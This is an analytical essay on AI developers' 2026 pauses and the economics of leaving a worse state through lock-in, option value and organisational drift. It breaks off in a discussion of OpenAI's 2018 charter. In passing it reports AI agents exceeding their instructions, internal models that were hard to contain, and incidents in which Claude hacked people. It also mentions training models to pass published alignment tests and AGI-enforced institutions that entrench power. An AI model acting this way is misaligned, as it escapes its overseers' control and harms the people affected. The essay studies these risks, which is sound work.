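OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the July shutdown. For the August restriction, it also gives percentages that show where the computing power went. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments.

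In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

It is possible to work out the rest from these three numbers. If Astra-class models had been using an amount *A* and other models an amount *B*, then

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

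so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%. The cut of 59.2% sounds like a company slamming on the brakes, but nearly all the chips stayed busy.

OpenAI draws much the same conclusion, that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will be put to other uses. Some of those uses presumably helped later models, because researchers often try an idea on a weaker model before a stronger one. A pause that covers one class of models is therefore less of a burden on the company than it looks, and slows its research less.

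The restriction still served its purpose of keeping a dangerous model out of systems that might not contain it. OpenAI didn't present it as a way to slow research in general. These figures cover only one week in August. The September halt applied to all of the most capable models, so it may have left more chips idle.

### Anthropic's delays

The longest delay in the table, which is also the earliest, was to the first version of Claude. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said Anthropic held the model back for roughly six months because the training method was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe the result was. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. Anthropic was then a small company with no product on the market, so it had far fewer customers and investors to disappoint than it has now.

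Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a finished model. It offered the model for defensive cybersecurity in April 2026 and released a safer version in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic product manager calling that release "deliberately more conservative". Keeping a model from the public makes misuse harder and costs the company sales. It doesn't have to slow the company's research, because staff can keep using the model.

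The delay that began in November is different because it postpones the creation of a more capable model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern of one, prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 technical employees are moving from teams developing frontier models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (Yicai, 2026, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*).

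The six-week pretraining pause comes closer to burning a lead than anything else in the table. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is right by that measure, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about 12% to 23% of the lead over China.

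But postponing the run by six weeks may delay the finished model by less than that, because Anthropic can keep improving its methods while it waits. The January run may then be better than the November run would have been. This is a small version of the overhang problem. Moving 100 people off capability work reduces the problem, and might slow the company more than the postponement does.

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei describes this as a first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

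How much a wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. If, to use invented numbers, a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, going without it for 14 days loses a little over two days of progress at the new speed, and going without it for 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would lose seven days. The wait therefore slows the company most when self-improvement is fastest, which is useful, but the present 14 days is too short to slow it much and is more like practice for a longer wait. It might help more by giving people two weeks to notice that something is wrong with the model.

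### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic had already withdrawn a stronger promise when it took these steps. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whether or not it was ahead of its rivals.

In the third version of the policy, from 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give adequate assurance about the risks. An appendix quoted in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* still requires the company, if it has a lead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or has exhausted its lead.

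According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's reason for the change is that the company needed flexibility. The reasoning behind Anthropic's bet also applies, since equally advanced rivals would probably carry on if Anthropic stopped. A weaker promise that Anthropic would keep might also be worth more than a stronger one it would probably break under pressure.

Even so, the change matters a great deal for any plan that relies on a late pause. In 2023, a dangerous model was enough to trigger a pause. Now Anthropic also has to be ahead, so the policy doesn't require it to hold back when it has no lead, which is when holding back would be hardest. Anthropic also gets to judge both its own lead and the strength of its own safety argument. When two companies' models score within a few points of each other, it could easily conclude that it has no lead left.

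The commenter imagines that Anthropic has a two-month lead and its safety researchers find that a model has failed on two of the three kinds of evidence they rely on. In this scenario, the company is losing perhaps $2 billion in market value a day. The commenter expects it to try the cheapest fixes before stopping any training run.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. This suggests that a company can announce a modest delay without investors punishing it, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors knew that the delay was short and did not affect current products.

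### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, before the pretraining delay became public, Nathan Calvin asked whether Anthropic's behaviour matched its warnings. Mowshowitz lists nine complaints. Four are about speed:

- Anthropic has set up a team to design its own chips.
- It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- It spends huge amounts of computing power on accelerating its own AI research.
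- Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks.

Calvin also criticised the revised scaling policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that puts no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. The remaining complaints were about politics. Besides the remark about second place, Calvin objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later backed away from the letter. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had shared, which would override significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system.

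Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the political matters better. He defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and said the four complaints about speed described ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. He then listed actions that were costly to Anthropic and good for safety, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that they cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

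The two lists are about different things. Amodei shows fairly convincingly that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but his only clear example of giving up time is Mythos, where Anthropic delayed a release rather than research. "Ordinary business" is also a weak answer to the complaints about speed, because a frontier company's ordinary business brings the danger closer. The pretraining delay that Amodei announced a month later is a better answer to Calvin than anything in the October reply.

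### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think it is already time to stop training. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

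OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about internal models, and its point also weakens the case for counting unreleased models as sacrifices, because companies can still use them for their own research. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. A company that withholds its best model from customers but uses it to develop the next one gives up revenue without slowing its research. Outsiders then know less about how far the most advanced AI has progressed.

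The employees' doubts are hard to weigh, since "many" could mean a small share of two large companies. But these employees have seen the models, and they were speaking against their own financial interests.

### Pausing when a rival is level

The pauses of 2026 were long compared with any company's lead. CA23 expects Anthropic's usable lead to be less than a month, so by that estimate a six-week delay would more than erase it. OpenAI's two halts also add up to about six weeks, or more than nine for its largest reinforcement learning run if the September halt stopped that run too. Yet by November OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's. Both companies therefore stopped work while a rival was close behind or level with them, which is more than Anthropic's current policy requires. This counts against the most cynical view, that no company will stop unless it is safely ahead.

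The pauses were very short compared with the time that safety research may need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic's six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. If five years were necessary, it would be about 2%. Lifland thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

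The companies also stopped under fairly easy conditions. OpenAI was fixing specific security flaws, and Anthropic named a likely restart date when it announced its delay. Nothing public suggests that a rival pulled clearly ahead during any of the 2026 pauses. Anthropic had earlier held back the first Claude for over three months after ChatGPT appeared, but it had much less to lose then. A long pause with no obvious end, while a rival wins customers and staff, would be a far harder test. The companies would probably face it without government help, since Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

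The first test will come in January, when Anthropic has said it will postpone the run again if it hasn't met its safety standard. If the run starts on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met the standard or started without meeting it, unless it publishes the standard beforehand and lets its embedded evaluators report on the result. OpenAI has set itself a similar test. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports that Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training unless they have such a case. He could publish OpenAI's case, and the names of the people who reviewed it, before the company's next large run.

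Both companies could also report the total computing power that goes to capability research during a pause, since a figure for one class of models can hide a shift to another. The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Kaplan have published would give a partial check. A long enough halt in pretraining should leave a flat stretch in the curve, but a halt in reinforcement learning, like the one OpenAI began in July, wouldn't appear there.

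The best test of a company's promises about the last stage of the race would be a pause during which a rival released a clearly better model. If the paused company kept to its safety standard for months afterward, it would be reasonable to believe those promises. A company that instead declared its lead exhausted and resumed training would still be complying with Anthropic's current policy.

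## Can the worse state be left again?

When a company pauses, what it has already built remains, as do its customers, chips and published methods. Anyone who plans to pass through a worse state has to deal with all of these before leaving it. In the invented example of a society that accepts a 4% annual risk for five years, the plan was worthwhile only if the society had at least a 77% chance of leaving on time. That chance can fall while the society waits, because each year changes what the society would give up by leaving and who would have to agree to it.

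Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices change the cost or availability of later ones. Lock-in is its extreme form.

### How a popular choice traps people

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that lock-in can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. The more drivers use one side, the better that side is for the next driver. Chance puts one side ahead, and soon everybody drives there, whether or not it was the better side. Offering individual drivers a small reward to switch would probably achieve nothing.

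Many technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presented the idea in its best-known form, with a numerical example. In a smaller version of that example, option A is worth 10, plus 1 for each person who has already chosen it, and option B is worth 4, plus 3 for each person who has already chosen it. People choose one at a time, and each takes whichever option is worth more at that moment.

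The first person can have 10 from A or 4 from B, and takes A. The second can have 11 from A or 4 from B, and also takes A, as does everyone after them. If everyone had chosen B instead, the first three people would have been worse off, but the fifth would have received 16 instead of 14, and everyone after that would have gained more. After eight people, the total would have been 116 instead of 108.

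| People already using A | Next person's value from A | Next person's value from B | Loss to the first person who switches | Total payments needed to get B started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 51 |
| 20 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 126 |

Each new user of A adds 1 to the loss of the first person who switches. The last column shows the total someone would have to pay newcomers until B was worth choosing without a payment (assuming they choose B when the two are equal). With 20 people on A, this total is 14 times what it was at the start. A payment of 5 per person would never persuade anyone. Arthur similarly concludes that small government subsidies won't revive an option that has lost, while large ones may drive out the winner.

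Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that real people are less short-sighted. If everyone knows the payoffs and expects many others to follow, they can choose B from the start. B's owner can also pay the early users and recover the money from later ones. In the small example, 20 users would get a total of 650 from B and 390 from A, so an owner who could collect part of the difference could easily afford the initial 9. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the common claim that the VHS video format beat a better rival by luck. They think it won because its tapes recorded for longer.

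Their objection works best for products that somebody owns. Nobody owns a safer world or can charge later generations for it, so a developer that switches to a safer but slower way of working bears the loss itself. A government comes closest to the owner's role, since it can pay the first developers to switch or make them all switch together. Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that coordination among users can remove lock-in altogether. If that is also true of AI developers, how locked in they are depends on how hard it is for them to cooperate.

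### Sunk money, new interests and lost skills

Money already spent can keep people in a worse state even without increasing returns. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. If we ignore interest, nobody would build it without expecting an income of at least $3 billion a year. Once it is built, the owner will keep it open as long as it earns more than $1 billion a year. A safety rule that cut its income from $4 billion to $2 billion a year would have prevented its construction if adopted beforehand, but won't close it now.

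Some people also benefit from the worse state and may resist leaving it. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that the early winners from economic reform after communism were a bigger obstacle to it than the people who lost their jobs. Some bankers, for example, were making fortunes from half-reformed financial markets and opposed the measures that would have ended those profits. They wanted reform to stop halfway, without a return to communism. Many politicians had expected conditions to get worse before they improved, a period the political scientist Adam Przeworski called the "valley of transition", and feared that people who lost their jobs would vote to undo the reforms. Hellman concluded that reformers should worry less about protecting governments from the losers and more about restraining the winners.

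In AI, the halfway point is a world in which companies have made the capability gains but the promised slowdown hasn't come. Investors, chip makers, employees with shares and government agencies that use the models all benefit from this situation. They can prevent a slowdown without opposing it in principle, if each year they think it should start a little later.

People who would object may leave. Suppose 55 of a company's 100 researchers would vote to stop at a certain point. If ten of them resign over an earlier concession and the company replaces them with people who would vote to continue, only 45 would vote to stop, and there is no longer a majority for stopping even though nobody has changed their mind. AI systems that replace staff could have the same effect, unless their developers train them to object.

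People also lose abilities that they stop using. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite evidence from several fields. After 12 weeks of working with AI, for example, experienced endoscopists had become 21% worse at finding potentially precancerous growths without it. In Park and colleagues' model, *H* is a person's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work that the person hands to AI. Skill changes at the rate

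α × (*H* + 0.01) × (1 − *H*) × (1 − *D*) − β × *H* × *D*,

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. Learning is slow for people with little skill left to build on. In simulations, skill collapses once AI reaches roughly 85% of expert ability. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the simulation's baseline.

Recovery from the collapse seems possible even under Park and colleagues' own equation, though they treat the collapse as practically irreversible. Recovery would be slow, since people who stop using AI completely take about five and a half times as long to get back to half of full skill from zero as from 30%. The model's estimates of forgetting are also rough, because each of the four main ones rests on a single measured decline.

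A pause could be less useful if researchers forget how to work without AI agents, particularly at companies like OpenAI, where agents already do much of the research. A pause that switches the agents off would then also stop much of the safety research that was the reason for pausing.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models users who decide whether to check what AI tells them. Skipping the check can be sensible for each user, but when most skip it, shared standards of evidence decline, and one careful user can't restore them. Hila recommends institutional rules that commit everyone to checking.

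### Trying a step before taking the leap

If leaving gets harder with time, planners can start with a small step and see how it goes. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models how governments in Eastern Europe could choose between introducing reforms all at once and in stages, without knowing how well they would work. A government that goes in stages learns from the first stage and may still be able to turn back. The benefit of being able to turn back is called option value.

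A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this works. A plan has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of costing 100. If a government carries it out in one irreversible leap, it is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

on average. Now suppose that a first step would reveal whether the plan is good. If it is good, the delay costs 10. If it is bad, undoing the first step costs 15. The plan is then worth

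0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 15 = 48.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the plan is good, *L* the loss from a failed leap, *r* the cost of undoing the first step and *d* the cost of delay, the first step is better than the leap when

(1 − *p*) × (*L* − *r*) > *p* × *d*.

With these figures, a government should leap only if it is more than about 89% sure of the plan. *On the speed of economic reform* reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation based on data from the former communist countries. In that simulation, even a fairly small chance of having to reverse a reform makes it better to reform gradually.

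But the advantage disappears if the first step is itself hard to undo. Once the loss from undoing it exceeds 85, the leap is better. If the government can't undo it at all, going in stages is worth only 14, because the government loses value to the delay and can't use what it learns. In this example, the first step must also expose at least 18% of bad plans to be worth taking.

Capability gains can be hard to reverse because a developer can't make others forget a method it has published. A model's good behavior may also reveal little about how a much stronger model will behave. A developer gets more option value by training a model in secure conditions, studying it and waiting for the results before releasing anything.

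Dewatripont and Roland also consider whether people will support the later stages. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explains that reformers should start with reforms likely to bring voters good news. This works particularly well when the reforms depend on one another, because stopping halfway is then unattractive and voters who like the early results will continue to keep them. Reform stalls when people with the power to block the rest are content with the halfway point.

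A plan to build powerful AI first and slow down later also starts with the popular part, in which customers get better products and investors make money. They can keep these benefits without accepting the slowdown, so early success creates no pressure to finish the plan. A law could create that pressure by linking the two parts, for example by letting a company sell its next model only after it has completed agreed safety work on the last one.

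Success can also make the first stage harder to undo. In a 1993 working paper, Dewatripont and Roland point out that businesses may wait to invest during an all-at-once reform until they see whether it will survive. Reform in stages can encourage them to invest sooner, and the investment then makes reversal less likely. This helps reformers who want the changes to last, but it gives anyone who has promised that a concession will be temporary a reason to limit investment in the first stage.

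### Which concessions can be undone

| Concession | What people can undo | What remains | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | Access to a model that runs only on its developer's computers; further training | Published methods, copied weights, and the knowledge that such a model is possible | Everyone able to repeat the work |
| A compromised partnership | Contracts, board seats and future payments | Money already spent, past endorsements, and anything the partner has learned | Often either partner alone |
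| Concentrated power | Legal powers, if courts or legislators can still enforce limits | Weakened rivals, loyal officials and collected information | Possibly the people who hold the power |

Capability gains are the hardest to take back once a developer has published them. Even if the developer keeps them secret, rivals may steal its weights or discover the same methods. Over time, more people also become able to repeat the work. If the computing power needed to match a model halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match after two years and $16 million after four, even if chips didn't get cheaper. Leaving the worse state might require the consent of three companies at first but dozens later.

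Partnerships are easier to end, because one side can usually leave without the other's permission, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed. But leaving becomes harder as one side comes to depend on the other.

Whether concentrated power can be reversed depends on whether anyone besides its holders can end it. Even well-meaning leaders may decide to stay in power, and if AI has replaced their soldiers and officials, nobody can force them out by refusing to cooperate. A legislature that can cut off an AI project's electricity can end its leaders' power more dependably than one that has only their promise to step down.

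Many plans involve more than one of these concessions. If a plan needs three exits, each with an independent 90% chance of happening on time, the chance that all three do is 73%. That is below the 77% needed for the five-year crossing.

### Institutions that AI could make permanent

Even oppressive governments have usually ended eventually. Rulers die, soldiers mutiny, successors change policies, and foreign armies invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed digital record of its goals, with enough copies to detect and correct errors. AI systems that never age could pursue those goals, check one another for drift, and restore any faulty system from a stored copy. If the institution could also defeat every outside threat, they think it could last for millions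 of years or more.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) against the objection that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over a long enough time. In a forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he names several developments that could make effects last, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that these things will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

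Some people who take lock-in seriously have questioned how well anyone has shown that it is possible. Holden Karnofsky, who represented Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. He did link to informal notes by Riedel, and *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled part of that gap. But no one has tested that paper's central claim, which requires AI systems to keep the same goals through enormous changes in their surroundings, and researchers can't yet guarantee stable goals even for the length of a software project.

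Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociological objection to scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI without much of a fight. He argues that these scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out organised opposition, conflict and sudden changes in public attitudes, any of which could reverse the trend. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could by itself cause great upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason not to treat lock-in as automatic. The objection is weaker for an institution that already has loyal AGI, since it could watch for opposition and wouldn't depend on its opponents' labour. Resistance would therefore probably have to come mostly before that point to prevent lock-in.

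Critics of temporary concessions can make their case without the claim about millions of years. In the invented example, the society would regret entering a worse state with a 4% annual risk if that state lasted more than about ten years. A regime with a 2% chance of falling in any year has an 18% chance of ending within ten years without anybody planning an exit. If AI made the regime ten times more durable, that chance would be only 2%, so even a modest gain in durability would leave little hope that a bad arrangement will collapse by itself.

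### Signs that an exit is still open

Arthur calls an outcome flexible if a small change in the value of one option can still affect what people choose later. His definition suggests a practical test, in which a government offers a modest reward, such as a tax credit, to any developer that waits an extra 60 days before using a new model for AI research. If some developers accept, they still have room to slow down. If even a large reward attracts nobody, developers can't leave the worse state by acting alone, though they might still leave it together.

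In Arthur's main model, some people prefer option A and others prefer B, and they follow their preferences as long as neither option is far ahead. Once one option has a large enough lead, everyone chooses it from then on, including people who prefer the other. By this standard, it is a bad sign when people join an arrangement they dislike. Many leaders of AI companies now say they would like the field to go slower, but they continue to compete, which suggests that the option of slowing down alone is at least closing. The pauses of 2026 show that it hasn't closed completely, but they lasted only weeks.

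Practice runs would provide more direct evidence. A company could have its safety team work without AI for a week, for example, and measure how much it still gets done. A government agency could move an important service from one supplier's model to another's. If the exercise becomes harder every year, the people in charge know that they are losing the ability to leave while they can still act. They could also publish a yearly estimate of what leaving would cost and list everyone who would have to consent. In the example of options A and B, such an estimate would have risen from 9 to 22, 51 and then 126.

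Whether concentrated power can be ended depends as much on the rules for ending it as on anyone's intentions. Suppose two independent bodies each have an even chance of wanting an emergency power to end. The chance that it ends is 25% if both must agree to end it, but 75% if both must agree to continue it. A power that expires by default is therefore much more likely to end than one that lasts until somebody abolishes it, provided that its holder would obey the deadline.

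The best evidence that a holder of power will obey the courts is a case in which it lost and complied. The injunction Anthropic won suggests that courts can still restrain the American government in a dispute over AI. But the government could replace Claude with other companies' models, so losing a case over a system its military couldn't replace would be a harder test.

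## Telling a deliberate crossing from drift

To leave a worse state, people first have to notice that the plan that took them there has failed. That is hard because a sound plan and a failing one both start with things getting worse. For example, a company might build stronger models now so that it can slow the field down later. Under that plan, there would be several years of stronger models and no slowdown. The same thing would happen if the company had never meant to slow the field down, or had lost interest in doing so.

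### Worse before better

Factories have a similar problem. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked. In the paper's model, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on the process's capability, which is how much each hour yields. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and the root causes of defects, and it decays when they don't. When managers add time for this work, output falls at first and rises later, and when they cut it, the reverse happens.

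A small version with invented numbers shows why this is confusing. A worker spends 35 hours a week producing and 5 on improvement, and makes one unit an hour. Each month, capability loses 5% of its value and gains 0.01 for every weekly hour of useful improvement work, so it stays level. The manager then tries one of three changes:

| Months since the change | Improvement cut to 2 hours | Improvement raised to 10 hours, and it works | Improvement raised to 10 hours, but the extra 5 are useless |
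|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 units a week | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 37.9 | 30.0 |
| 12 | 27.5 | 43.8 | 30.0 |

At first, nobody can tell the good programme from the useless one by looking at output. After three months, the good programme's output is still below the original 35 units, and slightly below that of the shortcut that will ruin the process. Managers could tell the two programmes apart much sooner by measuring capability, which by then has risen 14% in the good programme and not at all in the useless one. But they see output every day and seldom measure capability.

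Managers also misread what they do see. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers want six more hours of productive work per person each week and put pressure on the staff. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly skipping training and process improvement. The managers see a six-hour gain and credit the pressure with all of it, which is three times its real effect. When the neglected process starts to fail months later, they conclude that people are slacking again and apply more pressure.

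Some companies got through the bad period. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of an improvement programme. Managers continued because they had played a simulation game in which costs rose before they fell. Pumps that used to fail every 12 months eventually ran for 58. BP still announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which survived because a buyer came forward two years later. At Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs rose 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Keener managers at the plants that adopted it may explain part of the difference.

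The analogy doesn't fit AI perfectly. A company making capability gains sees its own figures improve at once, because customers pay more and the models score higher, while the danger that is growing may not have hurt anyone yet. So the early feedback looks like the first column of the table, where good news arrives first, even if the company sincerely believes it is in the second.

### Quitting too early and quitting too late

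The managers Repenning and Sterman describe tend to abandon good programmes too soon, but psychologists have worried more about people who stay with bad ones. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, 240 business students played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get $10 million of research money, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results and split another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

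When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it an average of $13.1 million of the new money, compared with $9.4 million from those who had not. When it had done well, the averages were $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Students put the most money into their own failing choices, a pattern Staw called escalation of commitment.

This famous finding has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more to the division with better prospects. FORRT's database of replications lists that failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

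Staw had the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues left out that step. This difference may matter for AI. If the writing caused some of the escalation, chief executives who publish long essays defending their strategy are more prone to it than the Polish participants were. That is a guess, though, and we should be less confident in the escalation effect than its reputation suggests.

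Motivated reasoning can occur without any earlier investment, as long as there is a conclusion that someone would like to reach. In an experiment from the 1980s, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while among men the amount made no difference. Kunda thought that people can believe what they like only if they can build a case that would look reasonable to a neutral observer. Such cases are easy to build in AI strategy because so few of its predictions come with dates.

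The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a kind of drift that can happen without anyone intending anything improper. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986, and at first expected to find managers breaking rules. The booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings to contain hot gas, and their designers assumed that the gas would never damage the seals, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers ran tests, calculated that a ring could survive more damage than they had seen, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and they treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

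On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA's managers objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle took off at about 36°F. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, but had compared each flight with the one before instead of with the original design, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

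Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions has come to light every week or two since late August. OpenAI's pauses suggest that it does not yet treat these small deviations as normal. Whether later cases get the same response as early ones will help show if that changes.

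Advice to persevere would have helped the factory managers and hurt NASA, and advice to quit would have done the reverse. Neither is much use without evidence about which situation applies.

### Five tests, and how to cheat on them

People who start a crossing can make it easier to judge by committing themselves before conditions get worse. Research on improvement programmes, escalation and drift gives some support to five tests, although nobody has validated them as a set. The tests are better at showing whether outsiders could detect a failure than whether the plan is wise.

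The plan should have **a stated destination and date**, and someone to decide whether the destination has been reached. This gives people a fixed standard for comparison, which NASA's engineers had but stopped using. A sponsor can cheat by choosing a destination so vague that any outcome qualifies, such as AI that benefits humanity, or by setting a date only for some easier milestone. Postponement is harder to judge, because honest projects run late too. Four short delays in a row should worry an observer more than one long delay with a good explanation.

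It should also have **a limit, fixed in advance, on how much worse things may get**. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets for it beforehand. The easiest way to cheat is to limit the wrong thing, such as spending when the real concern is danger. A sponsor can also raise the limit gradually. If ten reviews each raise it by 10%, it ends up 2.6 times as high without anyone approving a large increase.

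The sponsor should name **intermediate signs that would differ if the plan were failing**. In an invented example, an observer thinks a plan is equally likely to be a crossing or drift. If a new safety team appears in 80% of crossings and 70% of cases of drift, seeing one raises the chance of a crossing only to 53%. Audited figures showing that safety research has kept its promised share of computing power would raise it to 86% if they appear in 60% of crossings and 10% of cases of drift. Companies prefer to publicise weak signs, such as the new team. They can also optimise for a sign directly, for example by training a model to do well on the published alignment tests.

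**Exit conditions that someone else can trigger** address the problem Staw's students had. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one. A sponsor can still cheat in ways that can be hard to see, such as appointing a friend, keeping the outsider short of information, or letting so many people come to depend on the project that nobody dares to trigger the exit.

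Finally, a company making a deliberate crossing should have **a record of advantages refused**. A drifting company takes whatever helps it stay ahead, so real refusals are evidence against drift. But a company can advertise refusals that barely hurt it, or that it had to make for other reasons. When Amodei listed Anthropic's sacrifices in his reply to Calvin, he pointed out, by Mowshowitz's account, that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them. A refusal is most convincing when a rival then takes the advantage and the company still doesn't change its mind.

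### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI is a good case for these tests because it published unusually specific promises and has existed long enough to break some of them.

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole without needing to earn a return. They had pledges of $1 billion and encouraged researchers to publish. Giving up profit was a substantial commitment, but the goal was vague and the announcement set no date or cost limit. Within a week, Scott Alexander objected that making powerful AI open to everyone would also give it to careless people.

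OpenAI's April 2018 charter was much better. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An observer in 2018 could fairly have called this the most serious exit condition any AI developer had published. But the weakness was already visible, since OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and would settle the details case by case.

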